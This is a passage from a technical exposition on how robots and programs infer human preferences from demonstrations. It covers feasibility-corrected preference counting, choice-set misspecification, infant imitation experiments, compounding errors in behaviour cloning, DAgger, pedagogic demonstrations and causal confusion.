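Their program treats a plan as a sentence and each action as a word, and it learns a grammar that could have produced the plans it observed. Li and colleagues call such a grammar a *probabilistic hierarchical task network*. For the traveller who prefers the train to the bus, one rule expands "travel" into "buy ticket, get in, get out" (the train), and a less probable rule expands it into "get in, buy ticket, get out" (the bus). Hitchhiking would also reach the destination, but this traveller hates it, so no rule produces it.

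The program has to invent the rules, because it receives only the sequences of actions. It finds the pair of neighbouring actions that occurs most often, replaces the pair with a new symbol and repeats this until one symbol covers each plan. Some plans repeat a step, as when a traveller with a day pass gets on and off several trains. For these it adds a rule that can apply again to its own result. It then works out the most probable way to derive each plan and sets the probability of each rule to its share of the uses:

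$$P(Z\to XY)=\frac{\text{uses of the rule } Z\to XY}{\text{appearances of } Z}.$$

The new probabilities can change which derivation is most probable, so the program alternates between the two steps until the probabilities stop changing. A plan's probability represents how much the user prefers it and is the product of the probabilities of the rules that produce it.

This works well for simulated users who can always do what they want. After 100 example plans for moving packages by plane and truck, the learned distribution had a divergence of 0.04 from the true one, where 0 means identical. In a mining game with more repetition, the divergence was 0.52. But the rules can't include conditions, so the grammar can't express "in Europe, prefer trains to planes" or "walk when there is no money for anything else".

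### Counting only the real choices

Suppose a program has a record of 100 trips by the poor graduate student who would rather drive. On 90 of them the student could only walk. On the other 10 a car was also available, and the student drove 8 times and walked twice. The total is 92 walks and 8 drives, so the program learns that the student prefers walking, by 92% to 8%. But when the student had a choice, they drove four times as often as they walked.

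Li and colleagues' second example is a person who has to work on weekdays and is free at weekends. This person chooses only the weekend activities, but the week has five workdays and two free days, so the weekday activities occur 2.5 times as often.

The 92% is a good prediction as long as the student stays poor. Li and colleagues accept that if people's options never changed, there would be little point in distinguishing what they do from what they want. The distinction matters once the student gets a salary but the program keeps planning walks.

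To correct for this, let $U(a)$ be the probability that the user would choose plan $a$ if every plan were possible, and let $F$ be the set of plans that are feasible on a given occasion. Assume that the user chooses among the feasible plans in proportion to $U$:

$$P(a\mid F)=\frac{U(a)}{\sum_{c\in F}U(c)}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both feasible, they have the same denominator, so it cancels:

$$\frac{P(a\mid F)}{P(b\mid F)}=\frac{U(a)}{U(b)}.$$

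The odds between two plans are therefore the same in every situation that offers both, so the program can estimate them by counting choices in those situations. It leaves out the 90 days on which the student could only walk. On the other 10 days, the student drove 8 times and walked twice, so the estimated odds are 4 to 1 for driving.

Odds can also be chained. Suppose that a traveller takes the plane rather than the train 3 times out of 4 when both are possible, and on other occasions takes the train rather than a bicycle 5 times out of 6. Then

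$$\frac{U(\text{plane})}{U(\text{bike})}=\frac{3}{1}\times\frac{5}{1}=15,$$

even if the traveller never had to choose between a plane and a bicycle. The weights are 15 for the plane, 5 for the train and 1 for the bicycle, or about 71%, 24% and 5%. The program then learns its grammar from these weights instead of the raw counts. If two groups of situations have several plans in common, each shared plan gives its own estimate of how to scale one group to match the other, and the program averages them.

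Sometimes no chain of observations links two options. An earlier paper, *Learning User Plan Preferences Obfuscated by Feasibility Constraints* (Li, Cushing and colleagues, 2009), describes a user who prefers cars to hitchhiking and planes to trains, with no observation that connects the two pairs. The program returns "unknown" when queried about whether this user prefers cars to planes. It would also return "unknown" for corridors A and C if C had been locked for all 100 trips.

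The correction discards most of the student's record. With only ten informative trips, a 95% confidence interval for the share of driving runs from about 44% to 97%, so the true odds could be anywhere from 0.8:1 to 39:1. Chaining odds estimates together multiplies such errors.

The published algorithm also contains a shortcut that would undo the correction in this example. Before comparing plans, it pools two situations if one offers every option that the other does. The ten days with a car also offered walking, so the algorithm would pool all 100 trips and get 92 to 8 again. To follow the derivation, it would have to compare each pair of plans only in situations that offered both. Li and colleagues leave better ways of grouping situations to future work.

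### Sour grapes and Murphy's Law

The derivation assumes that desires and constraints are independent. Li and colleagues name two ways this could fail. The first is that people may stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in Aesop's fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they must be sour. A student who has similarly come to terms with walking might walk even on days when a car is available, and the odds would then understate how much a richer student would drive. The second is Murphy's Law, under which the things people want most are the least likely to be possible. This is less of a problem, because it leaves fewer occasions with a real choice but the probability of such an occasion cancels out of the odds.

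The conclusion changes if what the student wants varies from trip to trip along with the constraint. Suppose the student's department pays for a car only when a conference is 200 miles away. The eight drives then show that the student would rather drive 200 miles than walk, but they aren't evidence of how the student would prefer to get to the shops.

The formula also assumes that a new option takes choices from all the old ones in proportion. Suppose the student takes the car and the bus equally often, and then a second company starts running identical buses. A student who doesn't care which bus it is would still drive half the time and split the other half between the two companies. The odds between the car and the first bus would therefore change from 1:1 to 2:1, although neither option has changed. But if all three options have the same weight, the formula keeps those odds at 1:1 and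 predicts that the student will drive only a third of the time. Any chain that passed through the car and the first bus would contain the same error. The Boltzmann model has this weakness too, because it divides choices in the same way.

### How well the correction worked

Li and colleagues tested the correction on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They showed the program random pairs of plans and asked which one the user preferred. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "unknown" 0, so that guessing would average 0. They made the constraints as unhelpful as they could by making the plans that a user liked least feasible most often.

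| Task | Training records | Raw frequencies | Corrected frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving packages | 550 | 0.342 | 0.847 |
| Mining for gold | 600 | 0.605 | 0.706 |

The uncorrected program always gave an answer, so its score of 0.342 means it was right about 67% of the time. On randomly generated preferences it did slightly worse than guessing, because it was reporting which plan the user carried out more often. The corrected program recovered nearly all of these preferences when it had enough records.

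The gain in the mining game was smaller because the uncorrected program got some answers right by chance. Each extra use of a repeated rule lowers a plan's probability, so the grammar gives a higher probability to the plan with less repetition regardless of the data, and the simulated miner happened to prefer that plan. Counting "unknown" as a wrong answer did not significantly change the results.

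These simulations built in Murphy's Law, and the correction still worked, as the derivation predicts. They did not test the other assumptions, because the simulated users chose among their options exactly according to the formula and the program received the true list of options each time. For real people, Li and colleagues proposed having an automated planner generate the list, but they had not yet connected one or run a study with users. A planner could also work out that a bus left at eight but be unable to tell that the student had never heard of it.

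### When the robot is wrong about the options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examine what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's *choice set*, the options the person really chose among. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it, so the choice set contains only that pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

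A case from assistive robotics shows how much the robot's inference depends on this set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, imagine a user who wants a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright but can't steer it well enough with a joystick to avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. Suppose the user could spill either three quarters of the cup or all of it, and spills three quarters. The robot initially considers it equally likely that the user wants to keep the coffee in the cup or to spill it. Under the Boltzmann model, with each quarter of a cup worth one unit of reward and $\beta=1$, its belief after one demonstration is as follows.

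| Quarters of a cup that the robot thinks the user could have spilled | Belief that the user wants to keep the coffee in |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 (correct) | 73% |
| 3 only | 50% |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 12% |
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 5% |

With the correct set of options, the robot can infer that the user avoided the bigger spill. If it assumes the user could have done anything, it has to explain why someone who wanted to keep the coffee in would pass up three cleaner options. The last row gives the worst result because three quarters looks like the most the user could have spilled. More demonstrations only make the robot more confident. In the third row, the probability it assigns to the right explanation falls below 0.01% after five identical spills.

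Freedman and colleagues measured the effect on behaviour in simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, where a robot inferred from one demonstrated route how a person felt about lava and extra steps. They tried 24 cases of each kind of error and measured the *regret*, which is how much true reward the robot lost by interpreting the route with the wrong choice set instead of the right one. A negative figure means the error happened to help. In the table, "best option" means the best in either the real choice set or the one the robot assumed.

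| The robot's assumed set | Could the person have chosen the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options that the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options that the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

They excluded cases in which the person did something the robot had assumed was impossible, because the robot could then detect its mistake and fall back on a safe default.

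Most of the errors did no harm. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, since the robot's beliefs usually shifted too little to change its route. The high mean in the last row comes from a few large losses, the largest of which was 24.7 and accounts for half of the mean. The danger, as in the last row of the coffee table, is that the person chooses the best of several bad options while the robot considers only better alternatives. In one such example, the person had two poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. All the alternatives the robot considered were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

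The figures in the first two rows mirror each other, and a short proof explains why. Suppose that a person would make the same choice, $c$, from set $X$ or set $Y$. Let $V(S,c)$ be the true reward that the robot earns after interpreting $c$ as a choice from $S$. If the real set is $X$ and the robot assumes $Y$, the regret is

$$V(X,c)-V(Y,c).$$

If the real set is $Y$ and the robot assumes $X$, the regret is the same number with the opposite sign. So if the two mistakes are equally likely, the average regret is zero. In practice they aren't equally likely. According to Jonnavittula and Losey, reward learners have traditionally assumed that people can demonstrate anything the robot can physically do, so their mistakes have gone in only one direction.

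Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that their randomly drawn sets are unrealistic, and they also tested a bias that people might really have. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because "goal" sounds like the place to stop. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Adding that route produced a regret of 0.666, nearly three times the mean for random additions of the same kind.

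### Assume too many options or too few?

Since some error is inevitable, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large choice set. A large set is less likely to leave out the bad alternatives that the person avoided, so the worst kind of error becomes rarer.

Jonnavittula and Losey recommend instead that the robot underestimate the set of options the person had. They first consider a person who always picks the best option available. That person's choice is also the best option in any smaller set that contains it, so a robot that underestimates the set never rules out the true goal. At worst, it assumes the person had no alternative and learns nothing, as in the 50% row of the table about coffee. A robot that overestimates the set can rule out the true goal and become certain of a wrong one.

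The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Adding the full spill to the last set in the table for the coffee example raises the probability the robot assigns to the right explanation from 5% to 12%, which is the improvement that Freedman and colleagues want. Removing the three options that the user was too clumsy to perform then raises it to 73%. The ideal set includes the worse options that the person could have performed and omits the better ones that they couldn't, but the robot can't yet tell these apart.

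Waiting for the person to demonstrate the bad options would take too long, because someone trying to teach avoids them. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that with two options and $\beta=5$, the chance of seeing the worse one even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their program instead generates alternatives by adding small random deviations to the demonstrated path and by searching for similar paths that need fewer or steadier joystick commands. The idea is that anyone who can manage a complicated manoeuvre could also have managed a simpler one.

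Ten students tested this by steering a seven-jointed arm with a two-way joystick. The experimenters had made each of the three tasks impossible to demonstrate properly. In the coffee task, for example, the cup tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. One method was based on the assumption that the students could demonstrate anything, so the robot learned to reproduce their flawed paths. The new method came closer to the intended goals than either this method or one that used random deviations alone. The students also rated it significantly higher.

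In this study the controls caused every flaw, so assuming that people do their best was bound to help. Under the same assumption, a robot might keep straightening a cup that someone tilts on purpose to pour from it. The guarantee that the method never rules out the true goal also applies only if the user could have performed all of the made-up alternatives and never chooses badly.

### Infants and the adult with no free hands

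Infants who copy adults face the same problem, and a famous experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) seemed to show that they can solve it at 14 months. *Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely) discusses the experiment. An adult switched on a lamp by bending forward and touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free. For others, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants later got the lamp themselves, 69% of the first group copied the head touch, compared with 21% of the second.

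The explanation at the time was that infants take the adult's options into account. If her hands were free and she still used her head, using it must have some advantage. If her hands were busy, she had no better option, and an infant with free hands has no reason to copy her. The student's 90 walks are left out of the count for the same reason.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment and got the same pattern: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. They suspected that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket distracted infants from what she did with her head, so they had her wear the blanket for a five-minute play session beforehand. This time 11 of 15 infants copied her, even though her hands were as busy as before and the infants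 had had longer to notice. This is hard to explain if infants reason about constraints. A second test was less conclusive. When the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table as a distraction, 8 of 15 infants copied her, which did not differ significantly from either original group.

Paulus and colleagues suggest instead that infants copy movements that match their own. An infant who leans forward to touch the lamp puts both hands on the table for support. The adult did the same only when her hands were free. In one of their tests, a large button held the blanket closed, so the adult's hands were free but hidden, and fewer infants copied her. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, object that infants may not know what a button does and may have thought the hidden hands were busy. Zmyj, who had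 also worked on the blanket study, questioned both the original explanation and this rival in the same year.

Király and colleagues have since revised their original account. They concede that it was practically impossible to refute, because both copying and not copying counted as signs of rational thought. It also didn't explain why, in their new experiment, some infants used their heads to light the lamp when every infant had already lit it by hand, which was easier. They now propose that when an adult addresses an infant, the infant takes the demonstration as a lesson in how people are supposed to use the object. Using the head seems to be part of that lesson if the adult's hands are free, but if they are busy, the infant can take that as the reason for the head touch.

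In line with this, the difference between free and busy hands appeared when the adult made eye contact and called the infant by name, but not when infants merely watched her from across the room. Infants looked at her for about as long in both settings, which is some evidence against the distraction account, although looking time doesn't show which part of the scene they attended to. Most of the infants who copied her touched the lamp with a mouth, nose or cheek instead of the forehead, which suggests that they had learned to use their heads and not an exact movement.

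The basic effect doesn't always appear. In *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017) tested 63 children, and 46% copied the head touch whether the adult's hands were visible or covered. They had left out the shivering and the remark about being cold, and suggest that such cues may matter. Without them, a child might not have realised that the adult needed her hands to hold the blanket. An earlier study of 12-month-olds did find the effect without any spoken explanation, but the adult's hands were tied to the table.

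## Which situations and examples the learner gets to see

Even a demonstrator who can choose freely shows only some of the situations that matter. Skilled demonstrators rarely get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of getting out of it. If the member of staff always steers the mail robot down the middle of the corridor, the recordings contain no examples of what to do ten centimetres from a wall. A cloned policy that drifts there has no example to follow, and a wrong move takes it even further from the recorded situations.

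### How errors grow with the length of a task

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this can make the loss grow with the square of the task's length. In a simple bad case, a clone errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still in familiar situations, and after its first error it gets every remaining step wrong. By step $t$, the chance that it has already erred is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which is at most $\varepsilon t$. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is therefore

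$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\;\le\;T^2\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a clone that recovered at once from every error would get 0.1 steps wrong on average in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. A clone that never recovers gets 4.9 steps wrong on average in the 100-step task and 18.8 in the 200-step task, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the average number of wrong steps.

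Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning, by contrast, does not contain the number of steps. The two results are compatible because the quadratic bound assumes a given error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues assume a given number of recorded runs. Longer runs supply more steps to learn from, so the error rate can fall in proportion to $1/T$, and $T^2\varepsilon$ then grows only in proportion to $T$. Foster and colleagues' bound also grows in proportion to $T$ if each step can earn a reward of up to 1.

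Continuous movement is harder to handle. Foster and colleagues ask whether the clone ever chooses differently from the demonstrator, but a cloned steering angle is almost always slightly off. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore describes their setting as a poor fit for continuous control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some apparently harmless tasks, the clone's error when it acts on its own is exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrator's runs. If an error doubles at every step, for example, a deviation of 1 mm exceeds a metre after ten steps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that this growth slows if the policy predicts actions from slightly older observations. The policy can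 do this by committing to several actions at a time or by choosing a new action at every step from a delayed observation.

### Labelling the learner's own situations

The demonstrator can also supply the missing examples once the learner's own behaviour has revealed which ones are missing. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

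1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies loses at most about $uT\varepsilon$ compared with the expert. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that a single policy can achieve on all the situations collected, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and mistakes that lose five steps each, the loss is about 0.5 instead of 4.9. But if the robot can fall down the stairs, one mistake may ruin the whole task, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is then no better than for ordinary cloning.

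Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. An ordinary clone of a human player kept falling off however many laps they added to the data, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Its clone often got stuck against an obstacle, a position missing from the data. DAgger added those positions to the data, and the policy learned to get unstuck.

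DAgger also collects more labels, which alone could explain the improvement. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tested this with two sets of 26,373 labels each. Policies trained on the expert's own runs succeeded 66.7% of the time, and those trained on a set that included the learner's situations succeeded 87.8% of the time. Training on 111,555 labels from the expert's runs alone raised success only to 78.8%.

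*Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports that a policy trained on human demonstrations got through an average of 6.8% of the task on two harder tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket. One round of corrections raised this to 50.7% and a second to 79.8%. Several rounds are useful because a robot that fails at the first stage never reaches the later ones, so nobody can correct its mistakes there.

### When people give poor corrections

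DAgger assumes that the expert can tell what the right action would have been. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested this with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster of four. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more, and corrected 40 of the robot's attempts by watching a half-speed video and indicating with a mouse how it should have moved. The robot succeeded about 60% of the time when trained on 60 controller demonstrations, and about 40% of the time when trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 corrected attempts.

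The students had trouble expressing what they would have done. Five of them gave new demonstrations with the controller and then tried to reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. Unlike when steering, the students could not see the effect of each correction as they gave it. The robot's attempts also took it into awkward positions that required more complicated manoeuvres, such as backing out, which may have been harder to learn. In simulations with a program as the expert, DAgger did better than cloning when the learner could represent only simple policies, and equally well when the learner was more flexible.

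Laskey and colleagues also construct a case in which DAgger can fail with perfect corrections and unlimited data. A robot passes three junctions, and the learner can choose only between "always left" and "always right". The correct choice is left at all three, but a robot that tries to go left at the first junction slips right a quarter of the time, and the correct choice is then right at the other two. With enough demonstrations, left is by far the more common label, so a learner trained only on demonstrations chooses "always left", the better policy. But if DAgger starts from a single demonstration in which the robot slips, the labels are left, right, right, and the learner follows the majority. Every later attempt turns right at the first junction and receives the same three labels, so two thirds of the labels are always "right". A learner that could choose separately at each junction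 would avoid this failure.

Many later systems let people take control when the robot gets into difficulty, so that they can see what their corrections do. But according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy and the expert makes the system oscillate, which makes good corrections hard to give. Letting the expert decide when to intervene has tended to work well in experiments.

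Some corrections are also beyond the expert's skill. In a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the human operator in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) managed a precise insertion only about 40% of the time. Researchers can discard a failed demonstration and record another, but they cannot reliably recreate a robot's failure, so the correction has to work the first time. Making the arm move less for the same hand motion improved the operator's success rate. *Physical AI* concludes more generally that adding corrections helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures.

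### Fluent and deliberate demonstrations

Demonstrators can instead include recoveries from the outset. *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on four tabletop tasks, with 50 successful robot demonstrations of each. The robots completed the task 37.5% of the time from a normal start, but never from a start where something had already gone wrong, such as a badly placed disk. Adding 300 successful demonstrations by human hands raised the success rate from normal starts to 45.0%, but left the rate from the faulty starts at zero. Adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery instead raised the rates to 56.3% from normal starts and 52.5% from faulty ones.

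The failures in this test resembled those in the recovery demonstrations, so the result does not show that the robots could recover from a new kind of mistake. *RaC* (2025) argues that staged failures are probably not enough, because each policy makes its own mistakes, and recommends that people intervene while the policy is running.

A demonstration can also pass through the right situations too quickly. In *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed that a skilled operator putting a cap on a pen spends about 90% of the recording moving through free space and 10% lining up the cap. Ordinary cloning weights every frame equally, so alignment, which decides success, contributes only about a tenth of the training loss. In their "deliberate demonstrations", operators slow down near contact, make small corrections and sometimes approach slightly off-centre before recovering,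 so alignment takes up about half of the recording.

Liu and colleagues compared the two styles on six real tasks, from stacking bowls to opening a lock, with 100 demonstrations and 15 trials per task. They also tried showing the learner the alignment frames from the fluent demonstrations more often. The table gives success rates for the same model.

| Training data | Easy tasks | Middle | Hard | All |
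|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 90.0% | 40.0% | 3.3% | 44.4% |
| Fluent, with alignment frames repeated | 90.0% | 46.7% | 10.0% | 48.9% |
| Deliberate | 93.3% | 56.7% | 20.0% | 56.7% |

Repeating frames gave alignment almost as much weight as it had in the deliberate demonstrations, the equivalent of 88 frames per demonstration compared with 95. Liu and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining gap to coverage, since repetition can't create recoveries that nobody recorded. However, each of the three policies had only 90 trials, with 40, 44 and 51 successes, and even the difference between 40 and 51 would arise by chance about one time in ten. A separate model, π0.5, showed the same pattern on the hard tasks, where deliberate demonstrations raised success from 10.0% to 36.7%. Changing the model to predict short-term motion raised success with fluent data to 54.4%, so the fluent recordings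 evidently contained information that the ordinary model had not used.

Varied demonstrations can also make a learned policy less successful, as Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) found in a simulation reported in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*. They scripted sets of 30 demonstrations, all of them successful. Policies trained on demonstrations with consistent paths, grips and timing succeeded in 87.5% of grasping attempts and 62.5% of peg insertions. Varying any one of the three cut success to 12.5% or less on both tasks.

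Sun and colleagues then used an augmented-reality headset to train ten novices to demonstrate consistently, while ten others practised without guidance. Everyone later gave 30 new demonstrations with the guidance switched off. Robots that learned from the trained group lifted a prism 75% of the time, compared with 15% for the other group. In a test with five kinds of fruit two months later, the figures were 84.6% and 45.6%.

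An off-centre approach followed by a correction probably helps because it teaches the robot how to respond in a situation it will get into, whereas a different path through free space adds another way of doing something the robot could already do and leaves fewer examples of each way. But consistent demonstrations hide the other correct actions. When Sun and colleagues wanted a robot to pass an obstacle on either side, they asked for 30 demonstrations of each route. The robots used both routes, and the trained group's policies still did better, at 48.5% against 24.5%.

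### Examples chosen to teach

The learner also has to consider how someone chose the examples. Suppose the mail robot is working out which corridors it may use. Either only A and B are acceptable or all three are, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. It then observes five trips, all through A or B.

If the member of staff uses A and B out of habit, they would have made the same trips whether or not C was acceptable. The examples are incidental, and the robot should still consider the two hypotheses equally likely. Now suppose that the member of staff deliberately chooses each trip as an example of an acceptable corridor, picking evenly among them. A trip through A has a probability of 1/2 if two corridors are acceptable and 1/3 if all three are. Each trip through A or B therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower hypothesis by 3/2, and after $n$ trips the odds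 are

$$\left(\frac{1/2}{1/3}\right)^n=\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^n.$$

A helpful teacher would do more than pick at random. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, which they first presented in 2016, point out that {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely as random samples of even numbers, but that the first would probably teach a novice "the number 2". In their model, the probability that a teacher shows example $d$ increases with the belief in the true hypothesis $h$ that it would produce in an observer. In the simplest version,

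$$P_{\text{show}}(d\mid h)\;\propto\;P_{\text{observer}}(h\mid d).$$

An observer who expects even choices gives the broader hypothesis, that all three corridors are acceptable, a probability of 0.4 after seeing a trip through A and 1 after seeing a trip through C. If that hypothesis is true, a teacher who chooses trips in proportion to these probabilities shows C in 1/1.8, or 56%, of them, and A and B in 22% each. Leaving out C is then stronger evidence against the hypothesis than it would be if the teacher chose evenly.

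| What the robot assumes about the demonstrator | Change in the odds per trip | Belief that C is unacceptable after five trips |
|---|---|---|
| Has a habit unrelated to C | × 1 | 50% |
| Picks evenly among acceptable corridors | × 1.5 | 88% |
| Picks informative examples | × 2.25 | 98% |

The same arithmetic misled the maximum-likelihood learner in the 20-answer case, which mistook a habit for an even choice.

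Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach in this way. In their first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the others earned it if a partner who saw their moves did well. Sometimes two routes to the goal were equally short, but one initially looked like a route to another goal. People whose bonus depended on a partner took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach the goal.

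In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured squares. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and participants crossed the grid with each combination of safe and dangerous colours. People who were doing the task took efficient routes. People who were showing it visited the different safe colours and went back and forth between them, which carried no penalty. They returned to squares 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program, with no model of teaching, inferred the values of the colours more accurately from the showing routes than from the doing routes.

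A cloner would copy the detours instead, and the robot would walk in circles on safe squares. More generally, according to *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), traditional methods treat such demonstrations as suboptimal behaviour. This suggests building learners that assume they are being taught. In the simulations of *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), such a learner, paired with a teacher that demonstrates in order to teach, eventually inferred and reached every goal, while an ordinary teacher and learner scored 0.82 out of 1 on a combined measure. However, the designers of those simulations knew that the teacher was teaching.

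### Mistaking a worker for a teacher

A real robot may not know whether a person is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two mistakes it can make. A *literal* person simply pursues the goal, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that inform the robot about it. A robot is also called literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person it assumes it is observing.

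In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to infer whether it may also cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. If the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement, a literal robot puts the chance that the grass is allowed at one in three, while a pedagogic robot concludes that it is forbidden, because a pedagogic person would otherwise have crossed it.

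If the person was literal and the grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot is now certain, wrongly, that it is forbidden. In the opposite mistake, a literal robot watches a pedagogic person and still sees a one in three chance that the grass is allowed, which it could have ruled out. It has learned less than it could have, but it still favors the correct conclusion.

Milli and Dragan prove that assuming a literal person is the less costly mistake in any task where person and robot share the same payoff $U$. Write $U_{LP}$ for the payoff when a literal person works with a pedagogic robot, and likewise for the other pairs, with the person's letter first. Then

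$$U_{PP}\ge U_{PL}\ge U_{LL}\ge U_{LP}.$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The literal assumption is still not safe in every case. In the corridor example, a robot that made it (the middle row of the table) would conclude from someone's habit, with 88% confidence, that C was unacceptable.

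They then applied both kinds of robot to the routes from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were just doing the task. More surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. One reason may be that people vary. The literal model described 30% of those asked to teach better than the pedagogic model did. In a simulation with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot was still more accurate in the simulation.

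Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help either. A model can get better at predicting actions that occur under only one hypothesis, which already identify that hypothesis, while getting worse at predicting the ambiguous actions, where the robot needs help. Milli and Dragan suggest keeping the robot simple and making it easier for people to teach. One way to make teaching easier is to train novices, as Sun and colleagues did.

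## Copying the right action for the wrong reason

Sun and colleagues trained people to give better demonstrations, but such training does not determine which features of the demonstrations a robot will rely on. The mail robot's rule, "B on Fridays, otherwise A", would pass a test on trips held out from its training, because the coffee run, the real reason for using B, fell on a Friday in those trips too. The mistake shows only when there is a Friday without a coffee run or a coffee run on another day, for example after the colleague who gets the coffee changes shifts.

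### A car that brakes when the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images show the road and the dashboard, while the other's have the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so in the recordings "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's action almost perfectly. On the road, the first network brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only if the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The network with the covered dashboard has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

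The extra information does harm because the network's own actions produce its inputs. In the recordings, the light came on because a driver had seen the pedestrian and pressed the brake pedal. Once the network takes over, the light comes on only if the network itself brakes.

The mathematics of causation separates observing a feature from setting it. Suppose the driver brakes in 10% of frames. Then

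$$P(\text{brake}\mid\text{light on})\approx 1,\qquad P(\text{brake}\mid do(\text{light on}))=0.1,$$

where $do$ means that someone has switched the light on by hand, whatever is happening on the road. The driver would ignore a light that came on by itself. A cloner estimates the first quantity, but needs the second to drive.

To test this, the three researchers added the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks. In three Atari games, it appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Clones with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match clones without it, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input made the clone better at predicting the expert's moves on unseen recordings but worse at playing. The researchers also cite a driving study by Wang and colleagues. In that study, a network that saw the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator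 better than one that didn't, but drove only about half as far.

Their remedy first trains one network to act on any subset of the input features, with a random subset hidden at each step. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, so a pedestrian, a brake light and a road sign give eight candidate explanations of the driving. The program can then drive with different candidates and compare their rewards, or look for situations where the candidates disagree, such as a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off, and ask the expert what to do.

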